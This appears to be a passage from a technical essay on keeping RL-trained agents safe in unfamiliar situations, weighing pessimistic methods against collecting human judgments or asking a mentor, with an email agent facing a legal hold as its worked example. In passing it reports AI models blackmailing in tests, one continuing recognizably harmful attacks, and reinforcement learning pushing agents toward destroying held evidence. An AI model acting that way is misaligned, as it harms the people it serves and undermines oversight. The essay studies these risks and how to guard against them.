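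For any moderate $\alpha$, the worst-case loss is about the same, and Xiao and colleagues prove that no method does as well as possible on every problem. They argue for pessimism because the data are more likely to meet its requirements. Pessimism works if the well-covered responses include a good one, whereas optimism needs the data to cover every response worse than some good one. If five of ten responses, chosen at random, are well covered, their bound for pessimism is better than their bound for optimism at least 99.6 percent of the time.

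In a preference dataset, however, coverage depends on the model that generated the responses, so it is not random. A model trained to finish tasks, for example, may respond badly to most inboxes with legal notices. Optimism is still not a serious alternative in high-stakes situations, since it would favor deletion because nobody had tested it.

The blackmail tests of Claude 4 models showed that a model's fallback behavior can be unsafe. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can happen even when the reference policy imitates trustworthy people. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor has to give some probability to actions those people would never take, because its data does not rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then make these actions common.

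Suppose a lawyer would never delete contracts under a legal hold, but the reference policy has no data on legal holds and gives deletion a probability of 5 percent. The KL divergence of a policy that always deletes is only 3 nats from the reference policy, although it is infinite from the lawyer's behavior.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealized predictor. If a new kind of event and the reward are both simple to describe, then after the event, some policy with a nearly maximal learned reward is close to the reference policy. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, which takes extremely long. Current models are too weak to show the full failure. In an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B as the reference policy, reinforcement learning exploited simple behaviors that the reference policy had not ruled out.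 Cohen and colleagues describe this outcome as bad but not catastrophic.

A developer can instead specify a fallback, such as refusing to act. That still requires knowing what a refusal would cost.

### A worked decision

Suppose an employee asks the email agent to delete a folder, and a message says that the legal hold on it has ended. There is a 99 percent chance that the message is right, in which case deleting the folder gains 1 point. If the hold is still in force, deleting the folder loses 1,000 points. Leaving it alone gives 0. The expected result of deleting is

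$$0.99\times 1 - 0.01\times 1{,}000 = -9.01$$

so the agent should refuse. Deleting is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 99.9 percent sure that the hold has ended.

An agent that knows the true probability doesn't need pessimism to reach this conclusion, but an overconfident agent may. If it estimates the probability at 99.95 percent, deleting appears to gain about 0.5 points. A pessimistic method that lowers the estimate by 0.1 percentage points makes the agent refuse, which avoids the expected loss of 9.01.

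Refusing also gives up the gain in the 99 percent of cases where deletion is right. A lawyer's judgment on whether the hold has ended is worth 0.99 points, because the agent can then delete the folder if it has and refuse if it hasn't. That may not justify the lawyer's time. But if the same hold covers 10,000 such folders, one judgment settles them all and is worth 9,900 points. If each folder has a separate hold, each needs its own judgment, still worth only 0.99 points.

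The agent can also use both remedies in turn. If the answer arrives after 100 of the 10,000 requests, the agent can refuse those 100 and follow the answer for the rest, for an expected gain of 9,801 points. If it deleted the first 100 folders while waiting, it would lose an expected 901 points on them.

Refusing can also cause harm. For example, if the mailbox is full, leaving the folder alone makes the company lose incoming mail, whether or not the hold has ended.

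| Cost of refusing | Better choice without a judgment | Expected result | Expected result with a judgment | Value of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuse | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | Refuse | −5 | 0.94 | 5.94 |
| 9 | Refuse | −9 | 0.90 | 9.90 |
| 100 | Delete | −9.01 | −0.01 | 9.00 |
| 500 | Delete | −9.01 | −4.01 | 5.00 |

The judgment is most valuable when refusing and deleting are about equally bad. When refusing loses 100 points, a policy that minimizes the worst possible loss still refuses, because deleting could lose 1,000. On average, refusing then loses 91 points more than deleting.

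These figures assume a judge who is always right. When refusing is free, a judge who is right 95 percent of the time is worth 0.44 points per folder. A judge who is right 90 percent of the time is worth nothing, because even after that judge says the hold has ended, the agent is only 99.89 percent sure and should still refuse. Two judges who are each right 90 percent of the time and make independent mistakes are together worth 0.70 points per folder if the agent deletes only when both approve. If both tend to miss the same message, the second adds little.

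### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent can combine caution with data collection by acting alone in familiar situations and asking a person for help in unfamiliar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why the agent needs help. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that can learn only by trying them cannot guarantee a good result. A mentor solves this problem by showing the agent what to do.

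*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that can defer to a mentor. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a fixed share of the total probability, say 95 percent. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models. It also draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would get. If this exceeds the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

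Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened, such as the destruction of evidence, and this result doesn't require anyone to describe the event to the agent in advance. One possible model matches the real world exactly, except that rewards are zero forever once the event happens. No observation can contradict this model before the event. As long as the agent takes this model into account, causing the event has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

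If the agent's models cover a share $b$ of the total probability, and the model with the zero rewards starts with probability $w$, the chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-b}{w}$$

With $w = 0.001$, keeping this below 1 percent requires $b$ to be at least 99.999 percent. An agent that cautious will also avoid many harmless new events. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and the performance results hold only in the long run. The calculations are infeasible except with very simple models. Cohen and colleagues propose using a related imitator, which asks for help when uncertain, as the reference policy for reinforcement learning. In theory this would prevent the failure they describe, but it is too hard to compute, so they could not test it.

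*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity between situations instead of models of the world. The goal is to keep the total chance of catastrophe low, which is harder than keeping the average chance per step low. A risk of one in 10,000 at each of 10,000 steps gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe overall.

"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" first proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can succeed under two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The mentor's action in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar situations, a property called local generalization.

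In their algorithm, a learner trained on the mentor's answers proposes an action. The agent then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If the distance to that situation is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks for help and does what the mentor does. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Local generalization limits the added risk from each mistake to $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ measures how quickly safety can change with distance. With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, 50 mistakes add at most 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. As the period of use grows, a suitable choice of $\varepsilon$ makes both the total added risk and the share of steps that involve questions approach zero.

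The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions change later situations. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point, so an agent that destroys evidence on the first day can't make up for it by handling the aftermath well.

The number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions used to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. An email inbox probably needs far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with an existing dataset could reduce the number of questions considerably.

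The most important assumption is that the agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector, which does not exist, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. If the detector treats an inbox with a legal hold as similar to one where the hold has ended, the email agent may delete the folder without asking.

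An imperfect detector can still help. Suppose the agent would violate a legal hold in 100 of a million requests, and each violation loses 1,000 points. A detector that catches 95 percent of the violations reduces the loss from 100,000 points to 5,000. But if it also flags 1 percent of ordinary requests, people have to answer about 10,000 questions to catch 95 violations, and they may begin to approve requests without reading them carefully.

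In tests, Claude Mythos 5 continued attacks that it could recognize as harmful, which also suggests that developers should not leave the decision to the agent. Software that blocks every permanent deletion until a person approves it does not rely on the agent to recognize an unfamiliar situation. Each of the person's answers can also be recorded as preference data, with their choice preferred over the agent's proposal.

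### When each remedy is better

The theoretical case for active data collection is strongest for tasks with many steps. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compares data from a policy fixed in advance with data from a policy that can change in response to what it finds. For a single decision, the two are about equally effective. For a task with $A$ possible actions at each of $H$ steps and enough possible situations, even the best fixed policy may need on the order of $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ runs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. With four actions and ten steps, $A^H$ is about a million. Active collection avoids this exponential growth.

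Starting with a nearly optimal policy does not remove the exponential growth. Xiao and colleagues also criticize the evidence for pessimistic methods, because most benchmarks with good results use data from a slightly randomized version of a nearly optimal policy, and staying close to the data works best with data of that kind. A developer who has found a gap in a preference dataset cannot assume that the existing data is that good.

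Active experiments may be too risky when the stakes are high. An email agent can safely try deleting messages in a copy of a mailbox, but the copy won't show how a court would react to the deletions. People have to judge that consequence without observing it.

The best argument for pessimism is that nobody has to identify the danger first. A developer can collect comparisons about legal holds only after thinking of legal holds. A method that penalizes thin coverage can also protect against dangers that nobody has listed, if its measure of uncertainty detects them. It is also available immediately, while new judgments take time to collect.

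Pessimism is therefore the better choice when a response is safe and sacrifices little, especially if few other decisions depend on the same answer. For example, an agent sacrifices little by leaving a folder alone if the mailbox has plenty of space. A developer should also use pessimism while waiting for new judgments, if the fallback is safe.

Collecting data is better when the fallback is harmful or the same question keeps coming up. In the worked decision where refusing carries no penalty, a judgment that takes 500 points to collect is worthwhile if it settles at least 506 requests. The judge also has to be accurate enough to change the agent's decision, which in that example means being right more than 91 percent of the time.

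Neither remedy is enough when no response is known to be safe and nobody can judge the situation reliably. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application when no available mentor is almost always safe. For the email agent, the developer could remove the ability to delete messages permanently and keep the other tools.
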